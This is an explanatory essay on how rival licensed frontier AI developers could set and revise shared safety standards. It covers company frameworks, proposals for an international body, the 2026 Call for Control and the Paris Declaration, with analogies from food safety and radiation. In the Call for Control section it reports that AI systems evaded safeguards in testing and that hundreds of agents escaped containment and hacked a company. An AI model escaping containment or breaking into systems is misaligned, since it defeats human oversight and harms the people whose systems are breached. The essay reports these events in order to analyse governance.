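# Setting and Revising Common Safety Standards Among Rival Licensed AI Developers

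## What a common safety standard is and how it binds rivals

A common safety standard for artificial intelligence is a written technical requirement or test method that applies identically to every developer it covers. The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some lawmakers and companies have proposed that these developers should need a licence to develop or release such models. A public authority could refuse or withdraw the licence, and licensed rivals would have to meet the same standards while still competing with one another. As of December 2026, no international licence exists. Developers mostly follow safety rules they wrote themselves, and a few laws require some of them to publish those rules.

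For example, three competing developers, A, B and C, might each hold a licence and be about to train a model stronger than their last. The licensing authority worries that the new models could help someone with little scientific training make a biological weapon. To turn that worry into a rule that binds all three, someone has to write down the risk, the capability threshold (the measured level of ability at which stricter safeguards or a halt are required), the test, the safeguard and the licence condition. If any one of these is loosely worded, it can undermine the others, however strict they are.

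### From a risk to a licence condition

The safety policies that developers have published already contain wording for most of the links. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies. The company wordings quoted here come from the December 2025 edition, and some developers have since replaced theirs.

A common standard starts with a list of risks, which can be short or long. *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of nine bills, codes and pledges, shows that the US state bills all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation. A, B and C would have more to test under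 the European list, even before they set any thresholds.

Developers' risk thresholds differ in ways that are easy to miss. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares a model's help with what public research and existing tools, such as internet search, already provide. Amazon's baseline rises as public tools improve and OpenAI's does not, so in a few years the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. Meta's framework depends on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which leaves room to argue that people can already get the same help elsewhere.

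Developers may also test their models differently. A might put its questions to the model once, as an ordinary user would. B might strip out the model's trained refusals, give it software tools and let it try many times. B's test is likelier to find a dangerous ability, but it takes more work and may cause a delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, notes that company frameworks also differ in how often they require tests and in the buffer they leave to keep a model from crossing a threshold before the next test.

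Safeguard clauses vary even more. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required protection of a model's weights (its numerical parameters) against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders and the less inventive state-backed hackers. Meta's clause for its most dangerous category calls for protection "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so a developer could cite cost to justify weaker protection. Google DeepMind's framework would accept, among other grounds, security that matches what other models of similar ability receive. If A, B and C all adopted that last clause, each could justify its security by citing the other two, and the clause would set no minimum level.

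The last element is who decides what happens when a test goes badly. OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decide whether to release a model and accept any remaining risk. The framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, requires the company to pause further capability development if it cannot reach the necessary level of security, but G42 itself judges whether it has reached that level. A licence moves that judgement outside the company. A strict licence condition would forbid developer A to start training until the authority accepts its evidence, while a loose one would only require A to send a notice.

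### Measuring, requiring and enforcing

People use the word "standard" to mean a technical standard that sets how to measure safety, a safety requirement that sets how much safety is enough, or a law that sets what happens to a developer that falls short. Much of the dispute over who should write standards comes from confusing these meanings.

The framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contains both a technical standard and a requirement. The standard is a benchmark xAI built of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry. xAI requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions before it will deploy the model. This requirement is not law, because xAI alone decides what happens if a model fails.

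Suppose A, B and C all run that benchmark and score 4%, 2% and 0.5%. Engineers from all three firms could check the figures, agree on them and still disagree about whether 4% is acceptable. Better measurement would narrow the disagreement, because part of it is factual. For example, if a 5% rate held for each independent attempt, a user who tried twenty times would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). But a stricter filter also turns away legitimate biologists, and a slower release delays whatever good the model does. How much risk of mass death to accept for those benefits, and on whose behalf, is a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

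Legislators make such judgements openly. Early US state bills set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths, according to CSIS, and the final text of California's law lowered it to 50. No experiment could have determined the right number. Experts face the same difficulty. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that the computing power used in training should not by itself determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, but they did not agree on what a company should do once it breaches a threshold.

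A common standard could require A, B and C each to submit a safety case in the same form, rather than fix a single number in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind's framework already uses this method. When a model reaches one of the company's thresholds for misuse, staff build safeguards, attack them in tests, and write up why the remaining risk is acceptable. The company releases the model only after its governance body finds the case adequate. For models that could speed up AI research, the same review also covers large-scale use inside the company. Safety cases suit systems that differ in design, but whoever reads them must judge what is safe enough, so the choice of reader matters more than it would with a fixed number.

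### Why rivals might want the same rule

Safeguards take money and time. Suppose A needs a security upgrade that would take three months. If A expects B and C to skip it, A would lose three months of its lead and make the world little safer, because two equally dangerous models would still be on less secure servers. B and C can reason the same way, so all three may skip an upgrade that each would have accepted if the others were bound to it. A common rule would protect all three models while leaving the developers' relative positions roughly unchanged.

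Google DeepMind's framework recommends its highest level of security for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It adds that this level "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", a condition that only a rule covering rivals could meet.

A common rule would also spare developers from running separate tests in every jurisdiction. But developers' interest in common rules is uneven. A has to believe that the authority will hold B and C to the text, or it will reason as it did before. A rich leader may welcome costly requirements partly because they burden smaller firms more. A developer can also want precise wording to bind its rivals while its own obligations stay flexible. CSIS takes companies' support for the lightest frameworks as a sign that industry wants to keep making decisions to fit its own products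 and business models.

### What exists in December 2026

Developers first wrote their own rules. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary pledges, and four more joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces, signatories promise to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduce it, and explain how they chose those thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Home governments may advise on the thresholds, but each company sets its own.

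At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have been the start of a common standard, but the later summits in Paris and India turned toward investment and adoption instead.

The company frameworks did spread. Twelve developers had one by December 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, still counted twelve in September 2026. Of the twenty Seoul signatories, seven had published no safety framework by the time of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from late 2025. Among the seven were France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices. Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. METR's comparison found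 these elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
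| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The elements that all developers agree on are the ones that leave a company the most freedom to decide their content. Fewer agree on promises that could stop a product, and the fewest agree on whether testers must try hard. Policies can also differ in substance under the same heading. For example, one developer's last resort is to delete a model's weights, while another's is to pause.

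Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every best practice already in use among its peers would reach 51%, almost three times the median score. This is encouraging for a common standard, because developers could raise the minimum a long way by copying each other, but even their combined best practices would meet only about half of what the scorers looked for. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group, criticized some frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority, and gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek.

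Nothing stops developers from changing these policies, either. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy in three years, and the changes Zhu traced across the industry weaken commitments more often than they strengthen them.

Laws have begun to regulate the frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change within thirty days with a justification. They must disclose whether they used outside auditors, but they are not required to use them. New York has enacted a similar statute, and Illinois has approved a bill that requires outside evaluation. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The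 code of practice that explains how to do this is voluntary.

These rules share a structure but set no common limit on risk. The European code requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk and to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, but the signatories write the tiers themselves. California's statute requires a developer to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". If A published a lax threshold and kept to it, A could satisfy the core of the statute as fully as B could with a strict one.

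Licensing would go further. OpenAI called for licensing powerful frontier models in 2023, when safety was a top priority for many governments. The political mood then changed, and US states passed the less demanding bills while the stricter ones failed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with five leading developers to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The Center is the American version of an AI safety institute, a government technical body that tests advanced models.

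Licensing was proposed again in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan under which every AI company would need a federal charter, modelled on bank regulation and renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. The plan is a framework, not yet a bill.

Most rival proposals in Washington would let the government stop a model without requiring developers to get a licence first. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte,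 who had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A licence makes a developer wait for the authority's approval, whereas under either of these proposals it could go ahead until the government found grounds to stop it and, under Anthropic's draft, also persuaded a court.

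Those who want A, B and C under the same kind of rule disagree about who should write it and whether it should be international. Some want one international standard for every licence-holder, while others would keep national standards and make them work together. Some would have independent scientists draft the standards, and others would leave this to the developers, who are already planning an industry standards body. These disagreements depend on five questions: whether bargaining among rivals produces only what the least strict party will accept, whether standards can tighten as fast as AI improves, whether leading developers weaken the rules that bind them, whether governments mean the same thing by AI safety, and whether countries that accept each other's approvals still need a single standard.

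## The case for one international standard

Supporters of a single international standard argue first that harm from AI can cross borders. Suppose developers A and B work under strict national rules and C works in a country with loose ones. If C's model helps someone make a pathogen, the outbreak can reach A's and B's countries, whatever precautions those countries required. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways one country's failure can harm others. People anywhere can use a model over the internet, thieves can copy its weights, and an attacker can release a chemical or biological agent far from where an AI system helped design it. Running a finished model also takes much less computing power than training one, so a single theft from the least protected developer could equip many groups that could never have built the model.

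The same year, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warned that national rules may fail to manage AI's risks even inside the country that adopts them. They cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, training that costs $100 million today would cost about $1 million in four years, and developers in many more countries could afford to produce an ability that only A, B and C can produce now.

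Countries also compete for AI companies. If B's government demands a three-month test and C's does not, B can train its next model in C's country, or threaten to. B's government may then shorten the test to keep the investment. Trager and colleagues call this a race to the bottom on regulation, and Ho and colleagues note that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness. If a minimum standard applied everywhere, B could not avoid it by moving. In 2023 this race was mostly a prediction based on incentives, since there were few binding rules on frontier models for developers to avoid.

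Third, a single standard reduces suspicion. If A's country requires a safety case and C's country requires only a published policy, A can't easily tell whether C carries a similar burden, and A's lobbyists can always claim that it doesn't. A shared text narrows the argument to whether C complied. Trager and colleagues expect companies under strict rules to lobby for the same rules abroad, and note that this motive probably helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

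The danger of cross-border harm is a reason for every country to have adequate rules, but those rules could differ in wording. Suspicion is the stronger reason for identical wording. Trager and colleagues themselves want a shared minimum for threats to public safety, but would let countries differ on matters such as privacy.

### A body that certifies states

Trager and his co-authors, twelve researchers from universities, research institutes and Microsoft, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO). The IAIO would certify countries, and each country would license its own developers. A country would be certified if it had written the international minimum standards into its law and could reliably enforce them.

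The IAIO would write the minimum standard together with national regulators and companies, because a few private companies hold most of the technical expertise. Its board would include countries with frontier developers, countries without them, technical experts and civil society groups. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

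The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations, because the permanent members of the Security Council have diverging interests in AI. It also leaves open whether members would decide by weighted votes or by consensus, which could determine how strict the minimum is.

As an illustration, the co-authors sketched three licences that the standard could oblige every certified country to require:

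| Who needs the licence | Suggested trigger | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A developer, for each frontier model | More than 10²⁴ calculations in training | Advance notice of data, hardware and training method; a risk evaluation; security against copying and harmful modification |
| An AI company | Training above a set amount of computing power | Secure systems and a record of past compliance |
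| A data centre operator | More than about 1,000 specialised chips | No service to unlicensed companies or projects; an account of chips bought; reports on customers who train frontier models |

The data centre licence supports the other two. If A tried to train a model without permission, no licensed operator could legally rent it the computing power, and one that did could lose its own licence.

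National regulators would inspect the developers, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. It would check a country's law and whether the system works in practice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, similarly assesses countries against eleven practical outcomes. The main reason for this indirect design is secrecy, since an international inspector who studied A's training methods could pass them to C's government. Small countries without the necessary staff could ask the IAIO to inspect their companies directly, but would impose any penalties themselves.

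In support of that service, the paper quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its inspections to a lift company's. A notice saying that the owner of the house had inspected the lift himself would be less credible. But the same objection applies to the paper's main design, in which the countries with the most dangerous models would inspect their own leading companies, and the IAIO would check how each country's regulator works without examining the models.

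Secrecy also makes the standard harder to write. Suppose A's government learns that a new method has cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a tenth. The trigger of 10²⁴ calculations should then fall to 10²³ to catch the same models, but explaining why would reveal to rivals that such a method exists. A's government could recommend the lower figure without explaining it, as states sometimes share intelligence with the IAEA without revealing its source, but other countries would then have less reason to accept the figure. Trager and colleagues expect procedures like this to ease the problem but not solve it.

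Trade restrictions would push countries to comply. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export specialised chips there. If C's government kept its rules loose, C would save three months of testing but lose customers in every certified market, and might be unable to buy the chips for its next model. C would have a reason to press its government to join. Aviation already works partly this way, since the United States can bar foreign airlines if their home country's safety oversight falls short of international rules.

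Trade penalties often fail because they also hurt businesses in the country that imposes them, so each government would rather leave them to others. In the stronger version of the proposal, countries would have to write the trade restrictions into domestic law to obtain their own certificates. A government that kept buying from C's country would then put its own exports at risk, and avoiding enforcement would take more political effort than complying. This version would be harder to launch, and if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

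The proposal's best evidence that such pressure works comes from the FATF, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that outside pressure changes national rules than that the new rules reduce the crime.

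AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. If an engineer used C's model to design a machine part, a customs officer would see only an ordinary part. The co-authors acknowledge that software is difficult to control and that export rules would have to develop further. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects and can be in only one data centre at a time.

The threat of exclusion would probably work best on small countries that need access to large markets, and worst on the United States and China, whose AI and markets other countries need most. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a model that a government built directly for its military or intelligence services would need no licence, however capable it was.

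The IAIO proposal called for governments to settle the organization's structure within six months of a summit. It also acknowledged that a smaller group of countries might have to start first. That would be faster and make members more willing to share information, but the organization would lose some legitimacy in other countries. Governments have not created the IAIO, and the most prominent industry proposal since then begins with a smaller group.

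### Altman's US-led forum

At a lunch during the June 2026 G7 summit in Evian, France, the leaders and AI executives discussed an international forum to set standards for advanced models. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits the idea to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the forum would be a space for "the different democratic countries" to work together, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

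Altman set out the plan in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others under American leadership. It would set accepted standards, impartially analyze what models can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman also wanted it to restrain developers, including OpenAI, when commercial pressure pushed them to race.

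The IAIO plan would threaten outsiders with the loss of markets, whereas Altman would offer participants access to advanced AI. Dependable access to the strongest models could be very valuable to a country with no frontier developer. In June, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access had led Anthropic to briefly withdraw two of its models, so governments had just seen how quickly they could lose access.

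But that reward would appeal least to the developers whose compliance matters most. If C already has a model nearly as strong as A's, access to A's model gives C little reason to accept A's rules. If the United States led the forum, Washington could also influence who receives the reward. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent, and that agency kept working while the United States and the Soviet Union both built up nuclear arsenals. A forum of democracies would leave out China, the closest modern equivalent of the Soviet Union. China wants to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). If two blocs each had their own standard, the danger of cross-border harm and the mutual suspicion would remain.

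Enforcement is a further weakness. Inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but developers train frontier models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' offer on condition that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards be enforceable. It argued that a purely technical process would give the companies the uniform market they want and let governments appear to be acting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for more prescriptive rules, closer to those of the US aviation regulator.

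OpenAI has since described its aims in different ways. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 15 July 2026) presented American state and federal measures as the groundwork for a US-led global framework. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and managing risk. This is a weaker goal than a single standard, since compatible approaches can still differ.

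### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Governments outside the G7's inner circle made their own proposal on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement as the UN's annual meeting of leaders opened in New York. The statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards in testing and broken into real-world systems. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment in July and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

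The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Like the IAIO, this institution would set standards and check compliance, but the Call attaches no trade restrictions to it.

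Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The signatories therefore came from many regions but did not include the United States or China, the two countries with the leading frontier developers.

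Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, gave the usual reason for signing, which is that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' appeals at the UN on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and added that the urgency of the situation requires practical solutions.

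### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, some of these governments joined AI companies in a more detailed text. The Élysée, President Emmanuel Macron's office, released it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, instead counted six countries and ten companies.

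The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and test methods that should "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". The framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on models that act outside human control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. It could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and risk assessments, so that a regulator in one country could compare one developer's results with another's.

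Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise a way to shut down any model they control, even one still in training or used only by their own staff. Covering internal use matters because the July breach began in testing, before any release. But a developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls the copies, so it could keep this promise and still be unable to stop the model. The declaration acknowledges the danger that users will remove the safeguards from open models, but sets no rule against it.

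The commitment to outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. If one developer already lets an outside body test its models and another does not, both could claim to comply. The governments agree to offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation, and all sides commit to sharing information about serious incidents.

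The declaration mainly addresses the technical meaning of "standard", one of the three. It promises shared ways to measure danger, but it refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which can differ from country to country. Britain, Canada and Japan could run the same biological-weapons test on the same model and reach different decisions about its release. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

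The declaration sets no sanctions. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Dutch list includes neither xAI nor any Chinese developer. Fifteen of the twenty countries behind the September Call are also absent, including Germany and Singapore, although France, Britain and Japan signed this time.

Critics quickly objected that the text lacks enforcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but that voluntary standards for the AI industry had failed before and would fail again unless regulators followed up.

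The signatories do not appear to have answered this criticism directly. The closest they come is a commitment to "strict compliance" with those nationally recognized standards, overseen by national authorities. On this reading, the declaration doesn't need its own penalties because national law would supply them. A defender could add that agreement on tests has to come first, since no regulator can fairly punish C for failing a test that C's government does not accept. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, had made a similar point about the September Call, arguing that practical work must back international cooperation.

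The reply holds only where a national authority has standards to enforce. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies. The US federal government did not sign the declaration and has no licensing law, and California lets developers write their own thresholds. The declaration therefore adds no new penalties for the strongest developers on the list.

Britain may get a chance to widen the membership in 2027, when it will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, intends to make AI a leading priority of the presidency and wants to use it to advance international standards.

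## The case for standards set by independent scientists

Most plans for common standards would have governments and companies write them, and either could lose money or influence under a strict rule. Supporters of delegation would have independent scientists write the standards instead. Scientists who don't work for a developer have less to gain from a lenient test, and rivals who distrust each other might still trust the same committee. A scientific committee can also revise a test method at its next meeting, while a treaty amendment may need agreement among diplomats and then ratification by parliaments.

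Suppose C's government claims that a biological-weapons test exaggerates the danger from C's model. A's government would suspect it of protecting C. If a committee with scientists from both countries reran the test, published its method and reached the same conclusion, A's government could check the work. The scientists could have national loyalties, as long as they could catch one another's mistakes.

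Scientists seldom make binding rules themselves, but governments have given them different amounts of power in other fields. In food safety, scientists advise and countries vote. In radiation protection, scientists write recommendations and countries decide whether to turn them into law.

### Food safety: scientists advise and countries vote

In 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations' food standards body, voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The EU bans the drug and meat from animals that have eaten it. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted a limit because a Codex standard makes it easier for exporters to challenge such bans, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains.

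Codex took its scientific advice from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent experts. The committee's evaluation, available in the online library IPCS INCHEM, includes a study of six healthy men. Each took a placebo and rising doses of 5 to 40 milligrams, 48 hours apart. The smallest dose had no apparent effect on the heart. Heart rates rose by about 20 beats a minute at 15 milligrams and by about 50 at 40 milligrams. One man left the study after the 25-milligram dose because of its effects on his heart.

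The committee based its daily limit on the harmless dose, which was 5 milligrams for a 75-kilogram man, or 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. It divided this by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result to 1 microgram per kilogram a day, according to an abstract on Engormix, a livestock industry website. A person weighing 60 kilograms could therefore take in 60 micrograms of ractopamine a day, the amount in 6 kilograms of pork at the limit Codex eventually adopted.

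Scientists at EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, disagreed. They reviewed the evidence in 2009 and concluded that the study of six men could not support a daily limit. In its next review, JECFA (2010) considered new residue data, including data from Chinese pigs, and kept its recommendations.

Countries took much longer than the scientists to settle the limits. JECFA had recommended limits in 2004, and in 2011 Codex members voted 68 to 59 against deciding the matter by secret ballot (Alemanno and Capodieci, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, 2012). At the July 2012 meeting in Rome, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41 and to go ahead with the vote by 68 to 64 (USDA, *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, 2012). They then adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven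 abstentions (WHO, *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, 2012).

The EU kept its ban, and its ministers formally regretted the two-vote majority, according to 3tres3 (2012), a pig industry website. An earlier draft of their response, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), said that such a slim majority "undermines the credibility and universal acceptance of the standards". The draft cited scientific uncertainty and ethical concerns about animal welfare, and called for Codex to consider non-scientific factors too. The American delegates thought the science was largely settled and the opposition mostly reflected consumer concerns, but they too said that voting should be a rare exception to consensus.

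The scientists' advice could not settle a dispute that was partly about animal welfare and trade. But such disputes are unusual. At the same meeting, members adopted more than 270 residue limits for 19 pesticides, and Codex normally adopts dozens of standards a year by consensus. The United States and the EU were on opposite sides of the ractopamine vote, yet they wrote a joint paper asking for more money for the expert committees, which is good evidence that rivals can value the same scientists while disagreeing about what to do with their advice.

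Countries can still influence what the scientists study. The EU opposed asking JECFA to assess zilpaterol, a similar drug, because it intended to block any consensus on a limit anyway. The United States objected to judging a drug before the scientists had assessed it, and members put zilpaterol on the list for assessment after receiving legal advice. An AI committee would face the same problem if governments could stop it from studying a risk that would embarrass their developers.

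### Radiation: scientists recommend and countries legislate

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body of specialists that recommends limits on radiation exposure. Countries don't vote on its recommendations. In 1977 it recommended that workers receive no more than 50 millisieverts a year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose weighted by the harm the radiation can do to the body. In 1990 the ICRP lowered the recommended limit for workers to 100 millisieverts over five years, an average of 20 a year, with no more than 50 in any one year. It also cut its recommended annual limit for the public from 5 millisieverts to 1, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*.

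New estimates of the radiation doses atomic bomb survivors had received were one reason for the change, and public concern about routine emissions from nuclear reactors was another. So new science could lead to a tighter standard without a treaty negotiation, although thirteen years passed between the two sets of recommendations.

In a later draft of its recommendations, the ICRP said that nearly all countries had written its 1990 dose limits into national law. That is the organization's own account, but a government would have reasons to copy the limits. Setting its own would take experts and time, and if it chose a looser limit, it would have to explain to its workers why they should accept more radiation than workers in neighboring countries.

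The United States was slower. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was finishing a major revision of its rules when the ICRP published its 1990 recommendations. Its 1991 rules included the lower limit for the public but adopted only some of the other recommendations. The limit for workers stayed at 50 millisieverts a year. In 2012 the NRC's commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work on lowering it to 20.

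Most monitored American workers already received radiation doses below 20 millisieverts a year in 1989, when 1,422 of 109,990 exceeded that level. By 1999, only 26 of 129,951 did (NRC 2002). One reason may be that American rules also required employers to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", not just below the legal maximum.

In 2026 the NRC proposed removing that duty and letting workers exceed some annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed below a cap. The proposal follows a May 2025 executive order from President Trump, which told the agency to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk. The NRC argues that this assumption has led to overcautious and subjective decisions, and estimates that the changes would save industry about $9.5 million a year. The ICRP can't stop a country from moving away from its advice. If an AI panel worked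 the same way, A's and B's governments might adopt its thresholds while C's government ignored them, or adopted them and later dropped them.

### Why scientists rarely make binding rules

Experts do make binding decisions at central banks. In Britain, a nine-member committee sets the Bank of England's interest rate without a vote in Parliament. But the government sets the inflation target, and anyone can see from the monthly figures how close the committee has come to meeting it.

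AI safety has no monthly figure that would show whether a standard was too loose. If a committee set a threshold for biological risk too loosely, nothing might go wrong for years, and the first clear sign of the mistake could be an outbreak. Governments would also have to answer to voters for a decision they could not change. If the committee were international, its mostly foreign members could stop a country's most valuable companies from releasing a product. States usually keep the final decision for this reason, as they do under the ozone treaty, whose technical panel advises them.

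Even advocates of strict licensing tend to keep scientists in an advisory role. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes turning national AI safety institutes into licensing authorities. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the threshold that Trager and colleagues suggested. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. A separate Scientific Advisory Group would advise the board on new capabilities and risks.

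The US debate is about whether government testers should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the strongest models and recommend safeguards, but not approve or block them, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Anthropic's proposal that month would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank. The institute also noted that OpenAI's plan would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to test models on time, it would have little effect, even if its science were good.

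### The scientific bodies that exist for AI

AI already has international scientific bodies, but none of them can bind a developer. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, which published its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. About thirty countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated experts to advise on it, but the writers kept control of the content. The report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. It could give standard-setters a shared set of facts, but they would still have to choose the threshold.

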